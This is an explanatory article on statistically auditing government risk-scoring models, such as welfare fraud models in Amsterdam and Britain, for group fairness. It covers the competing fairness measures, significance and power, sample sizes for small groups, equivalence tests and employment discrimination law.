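# Statistical auditing of public sector algorithms when groups are small and populations change

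## What a fairness audit of a government model measures

Public bodies in several countries use statistical models to choose whose benefit claims to investigate, which student grant recipients to visit at home, and whose tax assessments to review a second time. A fairness audit checks whether and by how much a model's results differ between groups, and how certain those findings are. The groups are usually defined by protected characteristics, traits such as sex, age or ethnic origin on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Most of the arithmetic is elementary, but the data make audits difficult because a group may contain only a few dozen people, and the people the model scores this year may differ from those it was tested on.

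### From past cases to a flag

To build most of these models, an agency takes old cases whose outcome it knows and fits a model that relates the facts of each case, such as income, housing and earlier claims, to that outcome. The model then gives each new case a score, and a person checks the cases that score above a threshold set by the agency. Amsterdam tried out a welfare model of this kind in 2023 and then shelved it. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, and every application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions currently uses a model that the government's register of algorithms lists as the *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It estimates the probability that a request for an early payment of Universal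 Credit, a welfare benefit, is fraudulent.

Neither model makes decisions alone. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Municipality of Amsterdam's register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision. The British official who receives a flagged request sees no score and does not know that the model picked it. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group, and the model was around three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk in 2024/25. Human checks limit the harm a bad score can do, but they also mean that models learn from officials' judgements, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

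A flag burdens the person flagged even when the check finds nothing. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon an applicant to meetings and visit the home, and the city concedes that people entitled to welfare sometimes went through this. The burden in the British case looks milder. When an official approved a flagged request, the median delay compared with automatic approval was one day. That figure leaves out honest people whom the official turned down, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a much worse case, in which the Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that marked claims as suspect and falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most of the families had low incomes, and the scandal brought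 down the government.

### One thousand invented claimants

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 claimants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and the truth about every claim is known, including the claims nobody checked.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 800 | 200 |
| Claims with something wrong | 80 | 40 |
| of which the model flags | 48 | 30 |
| Claims with nothing wrong | 720 | 160 |
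| of which the model flags | 72 | 18 |
| All flags | 120 | 48 |
| **Flag rate** (all flags ÷ claimants) | 15% | 24% |
| **False positive rate** (wrong flags ÷ claims with nothing wrong) | 10% | 11.25% |
| **False positive share** (wrong flags ÷ claimants) | 9% | 9% |
| **False discovery rate** (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 60% | 37.5% |

The flag rate is the share of a group that the model selects for investigation, and it is much higher for group B. Equal flag rates are called statistical parity or demographic parity. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants who are flagged, and it is slightly higher for group B. The false positive share, which Amsterdam chose to equalise, is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group, and it is identical for the two groups. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong.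 It is higher for group A, where three in five flags are mistakes. Depending on the measure, the same 168 flags can therefore show that group B is worse off, that group A is worse off, or that the groups are treated equally.

Auditors often summarize a comparison as an impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the comparison group's. Readers can't interpret the ratio without knowing which rate it uses. The ratio of B's flag rate to A's is 1.6, but the ratio of the shares the model does not flag, 76% for B and 85% for A, is 0.89. The second ratio would pass the four-fifths rule, a US employment rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as a warning sign.

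Fairness measures also disagree on data from real applicants. Lighthouse Reports calculated that Amsterdam's first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants with nothing worth investigating, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, 40% of the time compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants. These figures imply that officials had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to be worth investigating.

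That difference drives the disagreement. Statisticians call it a difference in base rates, the base rate being the share of a group that really has the thing the model looks for. In the invented table it is 10% for group A and 20% for group B. Write b for the base rate, d for the false discovery rate, and call the share of faulty claims that the model catches the detection rate. Then in any group

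false positive rate = detection rate × b/(1 − b) × d/(1 − d).

The formula gives 0.6 × 1/9 × 1.5 = 10% for group A and 0.75 × 1/4 × 0.6 = 11.25% for group B, as in the table. The term containing b is 2.25 times as large for group B. To match both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, an agency would therefore have to catch a share of faulty claims 2.25 times as large in group A as in group B, and group A might fairly object to that. The formula rules out full equality on these measures while the model still makes mistakes and base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the formula supports when it writes that a smaller gap on one definition always means a bigger gap on another.

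The measures also require different data. An auditor can compute a flag rate from group membership and the model's output. The false discovery rate and the false positive share require the result of every investigation. The false positive rate also requires the number of honest people among those not investigated. An agency seldom has that number unless it also checks some cases at random, as the British department does.

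### What the law asks

In European law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The American term, disparate impact, likewise covers a neutral practice that falls more harshly on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In employment cases, the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

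For race and ethnicity, the European wording comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which applies to public bodies and social security. It doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality, so an audit that groups claimants by nationality measures ethnic origin only indirectly. It allows national rules to admit statistical evidence, and once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. The directive specifies neither a measure nor a size of gap, so in a dispute over the invented agency, each side could rely on a different row of the table.

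In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers programmes that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed from its Title VI regulations the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, so the regulations now prohibit only intentional discrimination. Enforcement of such rules had been left to federal agencies since 2001, when the Supreme Court ended private lawsuits under them. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) documents similar changes at the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor departments. The health department, HHS (2026), followed in July 2026.

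Disparate impact survives in Title VII, the part of the Act on employment, and in some state laws. The federal government now contests it in employment too. *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, a June 2026 Department of Justice announcement, challenges the guidelines of the federal employment discrimination agency. But according to the National Law Review, the departments kept one use for the statistics, as evidence that helps to prove intent. American auditors therefore still have a reason to compute the table, even where a gap alone no longer breaks a rule.

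### How much of a gap is chance

The table is enough for an agency that only wants to describe those 1,000 decisions. Auditors usually want to know how the model treats the whole stream of claimants the 1,000 came from, and another 1,000 from the same stream would give somewhat different counts.

The usual method starts from a null hypothesis, which the auditor assumes is true until the data make it hard to believe. Here it could be that the model wrongly flags honest people in both groups at the same rate. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. For the false positive rates, 10% and 11.25%, the p-value is about 0.64, so a model with no gap would produce a difference at least that large in nearly two samples out of three. For the flag rates, 15% and 24%, the p-value is about 0.002. By convention,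 a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it gives the range of values for the difference that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. The flag rate is 9 points higher in group B than in group A, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.4 points. The false positive rate is 1.25 points higher, with an interval from 4.1 points lower to 6.6 points higher. The table is therefore consistent both with a model that flags honest people in group B less often than those in group A and with one that flags them more than 1.5 times as often.

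Official documents sometimes overstate what statistical significance shows. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions writes that a statistically significant difference "represents a real difference rather than being solely due to chance". This is too strong, because at the 95% level about one in twenty comparisons where no real difference exists will still look significant, and an audit of many groups makes many comparisons. The department is more accurate when it warns that large samples make trivial gaps significant, and it judges the size of a gap separately.

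The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as showing that there is no disparity. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose the invented model really did wrongly flag 15% of honest people in group B and 10% in group A. With groups of this size, the usual test would miss that gap more than half the time. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, notes that a non-significant result from its own method looks the same whether the disparity is absent or the smallest group is too small to reveal it.

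When data are weak, the result of an audit can depend on which hypothesis the auditor tests. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, presume that the model is fair, within some tolerance, until the data show otherwise. They think this suits an outside auditor, for whom rejecting that hypothesis amounts to a finding of unfairness. An agency that audits itself might prefer to swap the two hypotheses, so that it needs evidence to call the model fair. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, similarly separate audits meant to certify a violation, where the error to avoid is a false accusation, from audits meant to screen for problems, where a miss is the worse error. The invented false positive rates would not be enough to find the model unfair under the outside auditor's test. With a tolerance of, say,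 three points, they would also not be enough to find it fair under the agency's test.

### Too few people, or the wrong ones

Small groups give wide intervals, and more data on other groups hardly helps. Group B accounts for about five-sixths of the uncertainty in the comparison of false positive rates, so if group A grew to a million claimants, the margin of error would shrink only from 5.4 points to 4.9. Intervals are even wider for intersectional subgroups, which are defined by two or more characteristics at once, such as older women born abroad. If group B contains 20 such women, 16 of them with correct claims, and the model flags 2 of the 16, their false positive rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 38%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this a "no-power zone", where the data cannot overturn the assumption of fairness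 whatever the model does.

Pass-or-fail verdicts are also fragile when their confidence interval contains the pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the pass mark, 6 flipped, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The comparison was made after the fact and the verdicts share records, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the direction is expected.

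Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases. An agency with too few people in group B can add cases from earlier years, but those people may differ from the current ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the people or conditions on which a model was built or tested and those on which an agency uses it. Suppose group B's base rate in the invented table falls from 20% to 10%, while the model's chances of flagging a faulty claim and of flagging an honest one both stay the same. The false positive rate doesn't change, but group B's false discovery rate rises from 37.5% to about 57% with the same model. Amsterdam had a large shift of this kind from the start. More than half of its training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while officials using the old process flagged around 7% of beneficiaries.

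Pooling several years can also hide a gap completely. Suppose the model wrongly flags 24 of 160 honest people in group B (15%) in one year and 8 of 160 (5%) in the next, while group A's rate stays at 10%. Each year has a gap of five percentage points, in opposite directions. Group B's pooled rate is 32 out of 320, exactly 10%, so the estimated gap is zero. Its confidence interval is narrower than either year's, but the estimate doesn't describe the gap in either year.

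Barcelona's public employment agency uses a commercial search platform to shortlist job seekers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 of its records from 2017 to 2022 and found the overall outcomes of men and women statistically indistinguishable, although the gap in shortlisting narrowed over those years from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. Singh and colleagues advise auditors whose sample differs from the population of interest to limit their conclusions to the people they sampled. This is honest advice, but an agency deciding whether to switch on a model next month needs conclusions about that month's claimants.

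Four kinds of evidence bear on this problem. Mathematics can show how many cases a test needs and which fairness measures cannot agree, given assumptions about the population that an agency may be unable to check. Courts and regulators in employment cases have decades of practice in drawing conclusions from statistical disparities, though their rules reflect what the legal system was willing to act on as much as what the data could justify. In a simulation, the researcher sets the truth and can count how often an audit method gets it wrong, but how well the findings carry over depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. Only audits of deployed systems show what happened to actual claimants. These audits have missing data on ethnicity and outcomes for only some people, and the population has usually changed by the time anyone publishes the results.

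## How many cases an audit needs

Before collecting any data, an auditor can calculate how many people a comparison needs. The calculation requires guesses about the rates in the two groups and a decision about how often the audit may miss a real gap. An auditor limited to existing records can use the same calculation to find how large a gap would have to be for the audit to detect it.

### Comparing two rates

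Suppose a model flags 10% of group A and 15% of group B. The number of people the auditor needs from group B is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA)/k + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

where pA and pB are the two flag rates and k is the number of people the auditor samples from group A for each person from group B. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, an online calculator, uses this formula, and slightly different versions give almost the same answers.

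The term pB(1 − pB) is the variance of a yes-or-no result, or how much it varies from person to person. It is 0.1275 at a rate of 15% and peaks at 0.25 at a rate of 50%, so a five-point gap takes more people to detect when rates are near 50% than when they are low. The gap is squared in the denominator and usually affects the sample size most.

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test, which counts a gap as significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A standard error is the typical amount by which the gap in a sample differs from the true gap by chance. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples would show a smaller gap, and the audit would miss the difference in those samples. Adding 0.84 raises the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting the gap, from 50% to 80%.

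With equal groups k is 1, and the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 683 people per group. That leaves one chance in five of missing the gap. Cutting it to one in ten takes 915 people per group. If the model flags 12.5% of group B instead of 15%, the gap is half as large, and the auditor needs 2,504 people per group to keep the chance of missing it at one in five. For the original gap and the same one-in-five chance, an auditor who decides in advance to look only for harm to group B can use a one-sided test, with 1.64 in place of 1.96, and needs 538 per group.

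An audit that tolerates small gaps also needs more people. In Singh and colleagues' version of the formula, the auditor subtracts the largest acceptable gap from the true gap before squaring. With a tolerance of two points, a five-point gap exceeds the limit by only three, and the requirement rises from 683 people to 1,897.

The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, assumes independent observations, counts large enough for the normal approximation, and a ratio between the groups that the researcher fixes in advance. Administrative records often break the first assumption, because the same person can appear more than once. In one comparison of hospital readmissions by race in *Same Model, Different People*, the two groups had 43 and 31 readmitted cases from only 38 and 24 patients. An auditor who treats each monthly benefit claim as a separate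 person will overestimate the power of the audit, perhaps by a lot.

### A small group next to a large one

Agencies usually have far more records on the majority. With ten people from group A for every one from group B, the auditor still needs about 429 from group B, along with 4,290 from group A. As k grows, the group A term shrinks towards zero, but the group B term doesn't change. With an unlimited number of people from group A the requirement is about 401. (If the small group is the one with the lower rate, 10%, the figures are 323 and 283.)

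Adding more cases from the majority cannot make up for having too few from the smaller group. An agency with 250 claimants in the smaller group would detect this gap only about 60% of the time, even if it knew the majority's flag rate exactly.

An audit can meet its target for the total sample and still include too few people from small groups. The clinical paper *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* considers a sample of 511 patients from a dataset of 20,413, the minimum that a standard calculation recommends for building a kidney injury model. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. For fairness audits, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) sets a separate minimum for each group, so that its guarantee holds whatever the groups' shares of the population. In *Efficient Active Auditing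 of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), the number of people needed per group grows with one over the square of the margin of error the auditor will accept, and the total grows in proportion to the number of groups. Testing many groups at once also raises the number of false alarms, which a later section covers.

### Measures that count only some people

Most measures count only part of the group, and all 683 people must come from that part. The table shows how many claimants the auditor needs to get 683 whom the measure counts. It uses the base rates and flag rates of the invented agency in the previous section.

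| Measure | Who counts | Claimants needed, group A | Claimants needed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Everyone | 683 | 683 |
| False positive rate | People with nothing wrong | 759 | 854 |
| False discovery rate | Flagged people | 4,554 | 2,846 |
| Detection rate | People with something wrong | 6,830 | 3,415 |

An agency that flags 5% of claimants would need 13,660 claimants per group to get 683 flagged ones. The table gives a relatively small sample size for the false positive rate, but estimating that rate also requires investigating people the model did not flag.

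The table also assumes rates of 10% and 15%. Real false discovery rates tend to be closer to 50%, where the variance is larger. In Amsterdam's first model they were 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch applicants. To detect that gap reliably, an auditor would need 739 flagged people in each group, or about 2,100 Dutch and 1,400 non-Dutch applicants at the model's flag rates. Detecting the same model's 18-point gap in flag rates would take only 116 applicants per group. An audit of a few hundred people could easily have found that the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but missed that it was wrong more often about the Dutch applicants it flagged.

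Singh and colleagues build this into their formulas by dividing each measure's variance by the share of the group that counts. Their example compares white and Black respondents using a model that predicts from American survey data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Detecting the nine-point gap in positive predictions, the equivalent of a flag rate, takes 855 people in total. An 11-point gap in the detection rate takes 1,379, a six-point gap in the false discovery rate takes 4,364, and a three-point gap in the false positive rate takes 6,540. These numbers differ partly because the gaps differ in size, but even at nine points, a gap in the detection rate would take about twice as many people as the gap in positive predictions. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points in how often the model's negative predictions are correct takes 846,671 people, though few auditors would care about a gap that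 small. The example uses the gaps found in the data as its targets, which is fine for an illustration, but a real plan should start from the smallest gap that would matter.

All these totals assume that the auditor uses the best split of the sample between the groups. This split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group a share in proportion to the square root of its measure's variance. For flag rates of 10% and 15%, it assigns 54% of the sample to group B and needs ten fewer people than the 1,366 that an equal split needs. The split matters more when the measure covers a larger share of one group than of the other. Suppose the model flags 5% of one group and 20% of another, and about half of the flags are wrong in both. To audit the false discovery rate, the auditor should then draw two people from the rarely flagged group for each person from the other. An auditor who can draw directly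 from a list of flagged people should take equal numbers from each group.

Random sampling requires many more people than a planned split when one group is small. Black respondents made up about 7% of the survey data. By the same formula, an auditor sampling at random would need around 3,400 people, instead of 855, to detect the gap in positive predictions.

Neyman's rule, from the 1930s, is still correct, but an auditor can seldom apply it exactly because it requires variances that depend on labels nobody has before the audit. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking samples of a system's output by hand, therefore uses it only as an ideal benchmark. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the variances from training data, earlier audits or a small pilot study. They warn that adapting the main study to the pilot can bias the result, and recommend pooling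 the estimates from both studies to avoid this.

Training data can also lead auditors to plan too small a sample. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data counted as worth investigating. An auditor comparing detection rates would plan for about 1,400 people per group based on that share. If the true share was the 7% or so that officials flagged under the old process, the audit would need almost 9,800 per group.

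When a fairness measure has no simple formula for sample size, the auditor can estimate power by simulation. Borchers, in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, did this for a measure common in research on student data, which compares how well a model ranks people in two groups across every possible threshold. The measure cannot be negative, so chance alone produces a positive value even for a fair model. Borchers generated artificial students with a known gap between groups, shuffled the group labels many times to see what chance would produce, and counted how often the value from the original labels could be distinguished from chance. With 500 students per group, the test reached 80% power only if the groups' AUC scores (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) differed by at least 0.1. With 1,000 per group,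 power was still well below 80% for a difference of 0.05.

### Groups with no flags at all

When a group is very small, estimating each group's variance separately can make a gap look far more certain than it is. Suppose a model flags 72 of the 720 honest people in group A and none of the 20 honest people in a smaller group. The estimated variance for the smaller group is 0 × 1, or zero, as if its rate were known exactly, so the ten-percentage-point gap comes out at almost nine standard errors. But if the model flagged honest people in both groups at the same 10% rate, it would flag none of the 20 about 12% of the time. The data are compatible with a true rate for the smaller group anywhere from 0 to about 17%.

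*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) identifies the same fault in methods that train models to be fair, where a few tiny groups with rates near 0 or 1 can dominate the calculation. It replaces the usual test with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which never divides by an estimated variance. Impact ratios are undefined when the comparison group's rate is zero. Exact tests, which the next section describes, avoid the normal approximation.

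Some auditors set a minimum number of cases. *Same Model, Different People* reports flag-type rates only for groups with at least 100 records, and error rates only for groups that also have at least 30 cases with the outcome and 30 without it. These minimums exclude the least reliable estimates, but they don't ensure enough statistical power to detect a disparity. With 30 people in the small group and an unlimited comparison group flagged at 10%, the model would have to flag about 34% of the small group for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

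### The smallest gap an audit could detect

That last figure is a minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap that a test with a given sample would find with a given power, usually 80%. To get it, the auditor solves the sample size formula for the gap instead of for n. The table assumes that the model flags 10% of a very large comparison group.

| People in the small group | Smallest detectable gap | Flag rate the group must really have |
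|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.7 points | 27.7% |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 21.5% |
| 200 | 7.5 points | 17.5% |
| 400 | 5.0 points | 15.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 13.0% |

With 100 people, an audit would fail about three times in ten to detect a model that flags the small group twice as often as everyone else.

An audit report that mentions only "no significant difference" leaves out the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect. In the invented agency's comparison of false positive rates, which found no significant gap, this minimum detectable difference was about nine points. The model could have wrongly flagged nearly twice as large a share of group B as of the other group and still had a fair chance of passing. Readers who think a five-point gap is serious can see from the nine-point figure that the audit was unlikely to find one.

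The auditor can compute the figure before seeing any results, which makes it hard to adjust afterwards. It differs from power calculated at the observed gap, which only restates the p-value. A confidence interval for the observed gap gives different information, so a good report contains both the figure and the interval.

*KAISEN* calculates the minimum detectable difference from the number of people in the smallest group who have the outcome, because the detection rate uses only those people. None of its subgroups was large enough to detect a gap of five points reliably. The ratio of each observed gap to its minimum detectable difference predicted which comparisons would reach significance far better than the size of the gap alone. Which disparities such an audit finds "significant" therefore depends partly on which groups are large.

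*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) examines how extreme a group's rate must be, given the group's size, before a test can reject the hypothesis of no gap. If the model flags 10% of everyone and the group has five members, it must flag at least three of them, since it would flag two or more by chance about 8% of the time. At this rate, a test can never show that the model flags a one-person group too often. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, which builds on this work, reports that a test detected the same gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and 95% when it had 120. It recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference, calling such small groups "unresolved", and turning to evidence about how the agency built and used the model.

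### Who bears the uncertainty

An ordinary test assumes the model is fair, so when the evidence is unclear, the members of a small group bear the risk that it isn't. An equivalence test assumes instead that the gap between groups is at least as large as a stated limit, and the agency has to produce data that rule this out.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for regulators of insurance and credit prices. Drug regulators use these tests to judge whether two medicines have the same effect. The auditor sets a limit, say five points, and then computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The model passes only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each direction.

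Suppose a model flags 230 of 2,000 people in the majority (11.5%) and 30 of 200 in a minority (15%). The minority's rate is 3.5 points higher. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.14, so an auditor who presumes fairness has no grounds to object, and the agency can go ahead. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 7.8 points. Because it extends past the five-point limit, an auditor who uses the equivalence test does not clear the model.

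Large samples can reverse the results, so that a model fails the ordinary test but passes the equivalence test. If a national agency flags 10% of one group and 10.5% of another, with 50,000 people in each, the ordinary test finds a significant disparity (p is about 0.009). The interval for the gap runs from 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so the model easily passes the equivalence test.

An algorithm can fall short of passing without being shown to be unfair. Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass if the interval lies entirely inside the limits, fail if it lies entirely outside them, and "insufficient information" if it crosses a limit. The verdict for the minority of 200 is "insufficient information", so the audit needs more data.

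The sample an agency needs to pass an audit depends on how far the true gap between the groups' flag rates is from the limit. If the model flags exactly 10% of both groups and the limit is five percentage points, a sample of 617 people per group gives the agency an 80% chance of passing. For the same chance, it needs 1,344 per group if the true gap is two points, and about 13,000 if the gap is four points, which is still within the limit.

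An audit's result depends heavily on the limit it sets for acceptable differences. Huang and Hooker tested quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, comparing zip codes where most residents were not white with other zip codes of similar risk. They required the price ratio to stay within a band based on the four-fifths rule and the price gap to stay below 5% of the average premium. USAA Casualty charged about 9.5% more in the mostly non-white zip codes, which was well within the first limit but well outside the second, so it failed. The other 33 insurers also failed. The comparison used one standard driver profile and looked at neighborhoods instead of individuals, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the companies.

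The choice of presumption also affects how much data anyone collects. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules ask for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify which hypothesis the auditor should test. If the tool is presumed to comply, employers have a reason to release as little data as possible, because only more data could overturn that presumption. The requirement also makes little sense for a fair tool under that presumption, since a statistically significant result can reject a hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the tool is presumed not to comply, employers have a reason to release more data.

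Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) make the same point about incentives in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They call the two approaches the optimist's and the pessimist's, and compare each group's accuracy with a fixed minimum instead of with another group's. They worried that the optimist's test would reward collecting less data, but in their experiments on benchmark datasets its fairness score tended to rise as the data grew. This is only limited reassurance for audits, because the added data also trained a better model. An agency that gathers more audit records on a finished model can only learn how good or bad the model already is.

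Their formulas give a wide undecided zone for small groups. If the minimum accuracy is 70% and the group has 20 people, the optimist condemns the model when it is correct for 10 or fewer, and the pessimist clears it when it is correct for 17 or more. Between 11 and 16, the verdict depends on the presumption. With 1,000 people, the undecided zone narrows to accuracies between roughly 68% and 72%.

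The main objection to putting the burden of proof on the agency is that small groups could never be cleared, and the arithmetic supports it. If the gap in flag rates must be within five percentage points, and the model flags 10% of a majority group so large that its sampling error is negligible, a group of fewer than 98 people cannot pass. Even an observed gap of zero would have a confidence interval that extends beyond the limit. For an 80% chance of passing, the group needs about 309 people, even if the model treats both groups identically. An agency that had to clear every group could not use any model in a place with a small minority.

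One option is to relax the standard for small groups. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that with a limit of 0.01, any group smaller than 1% of the population would have no protection, however badly the model treated it. Another option is to accept more false alarms, as a screening test designed by Tang and colleagues does. With the settings in their simulations and a large sample, the test raises an alarm about 13% of the time when the gap is exactly at the limit, compared with 5% for their formal test. They intend an alarm to prompt a closer look, not to count as a finding against the agency.

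The objection is strongest if an agency may not use a model that the test hasn't cleared. But banning the model would send the agency back to officials choosing cases by hand, and an equivalence test could not clear them either, because they make decisions about the same few dozen people. For groups this small, the test can't settle whether to use the model. The agency has to decide on other grounds, such as how much harm a wrong flag does and whether it can check some cases at random to learn more.

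## What employment discrimination testing offers

American courts and enforcement agencies have argued over uneven selection rates in hiring for half a century, often with data on fewer people than a benefits agency handles in a month. Auditors of government models took the four-fifths rule and most of their significance tests from those arguments. Much of what they borrowed works as well for decisions to flag people as for job offers, but the four-fifths rule works less well for flags.

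### How statistics entered employment law

The doctrine of disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements had little to do with job performance and excluded Black applicants more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such practices even when the employer does not intend to discriminate. Courts then needed a way to tell whether a difference in effects was real or due to chance.

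Courts hearing employment discrimination cases took their threshold for statistical significance from a case about juries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a man convicted in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. They were 79.1% of the population, but only 339 of the 870 people the county had summoned over 11 years. Random drawing would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that for samples this large, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the drawing was random. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05, and three to about 0.003.

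Three months later the Court applied the idea to hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. A suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Whether that number was unusually low depended almost entirely on the comparison population. In the whole area, including the city of St. Louis, 15.4% of teachers were Black. At that rate the district should have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which population was the right one.

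In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, as published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider the procedure's results over a longer period, or its results at another employer that used it in the same way and in similar circumstances. If an employer keeps no data, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records when the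 group is underrepresented in the job.

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines gives an example with 80 white applicants and 20 Black applicants. The employer hires 16 of the white applicants (20%) and 3 of the Black applicants (15%). The impact ratio is 0.75, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule. But if it had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from figures like these without other evidence.

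### Six flags out of twenty

If a fraud model screens the same 100 people and flags 6 of the 20 in group B and 12 of the 80 in group A, the flag rates are 30% for group B and 15% for group A.

The z-test, the usual test in employment cases, divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which the auditor computes from the overall flag rate:

z = (pB − pA) / √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

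Here p is 0.18, the standard error is 0.096, and z is 1.56, which is well below 1.96 and gives a p-value of about 0.12. But the z-test relies on the normal approximation, which an auditor has some reason to distrust when the smaller group has only six flags.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It calculates how likely each split of the 18 flags between the groups would be if the flags were assigned at random among the 100 people. Group B would receive 3.6 flags on average, exactly six 7.6% of the time, and six or more 11.1% of the time. The last figure is the one-sided p-value for harm to group B. A two-sided test also counts splits at the other end that are no more likely than the observed one, here zero or one flag in group B, and gives 0.19. Group B's flag rate is twice group A's, but the exact test does not reject at 5%. With 12 flags in group A, the two-sided test would reject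 only if the model flagged at least 8 of the 20 people in group B, since seven flags give a p-value of 0.056.

The exact test is also stricter than its nominal significance level, because flags come in whole numbers and only certain p-values are possible. With 18 flags, an auditor running the one-sided test at 5% can reject only when seven or more fall on group B, which happens 3.5% of the time under a fair model. The mid-p correction partly offsets this by counting only half the probability of the observed result. It lowers the two-sided p-value for six flags on group B from 0.19 to 0.15, which is still above 5%. For seven flags, it lowers the p-value from 0.056 to 0.039, making the result significant. Mid-p doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate below 5%, though in practice the rate rarely exceeds 5% by much.

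An auditor should choose between the two tests before seeing the table. Fisher's test fits best when the number of flags is fixed, for example because the agency has investigators for 18 cases a week. When the model flags everyone above a threshold, the total varies too, and Fisher's test is more cautious than necessary. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for Adverse Impact When Sample Size Is Small*, compared the common tests by simulation. The ordinary z-test did reasonably well except in extremely small samples, and they advised against Fisher's test because it missed too many real disparities. They also found that every test had low power when samples were small, so the choice of test matters less than the number of people.

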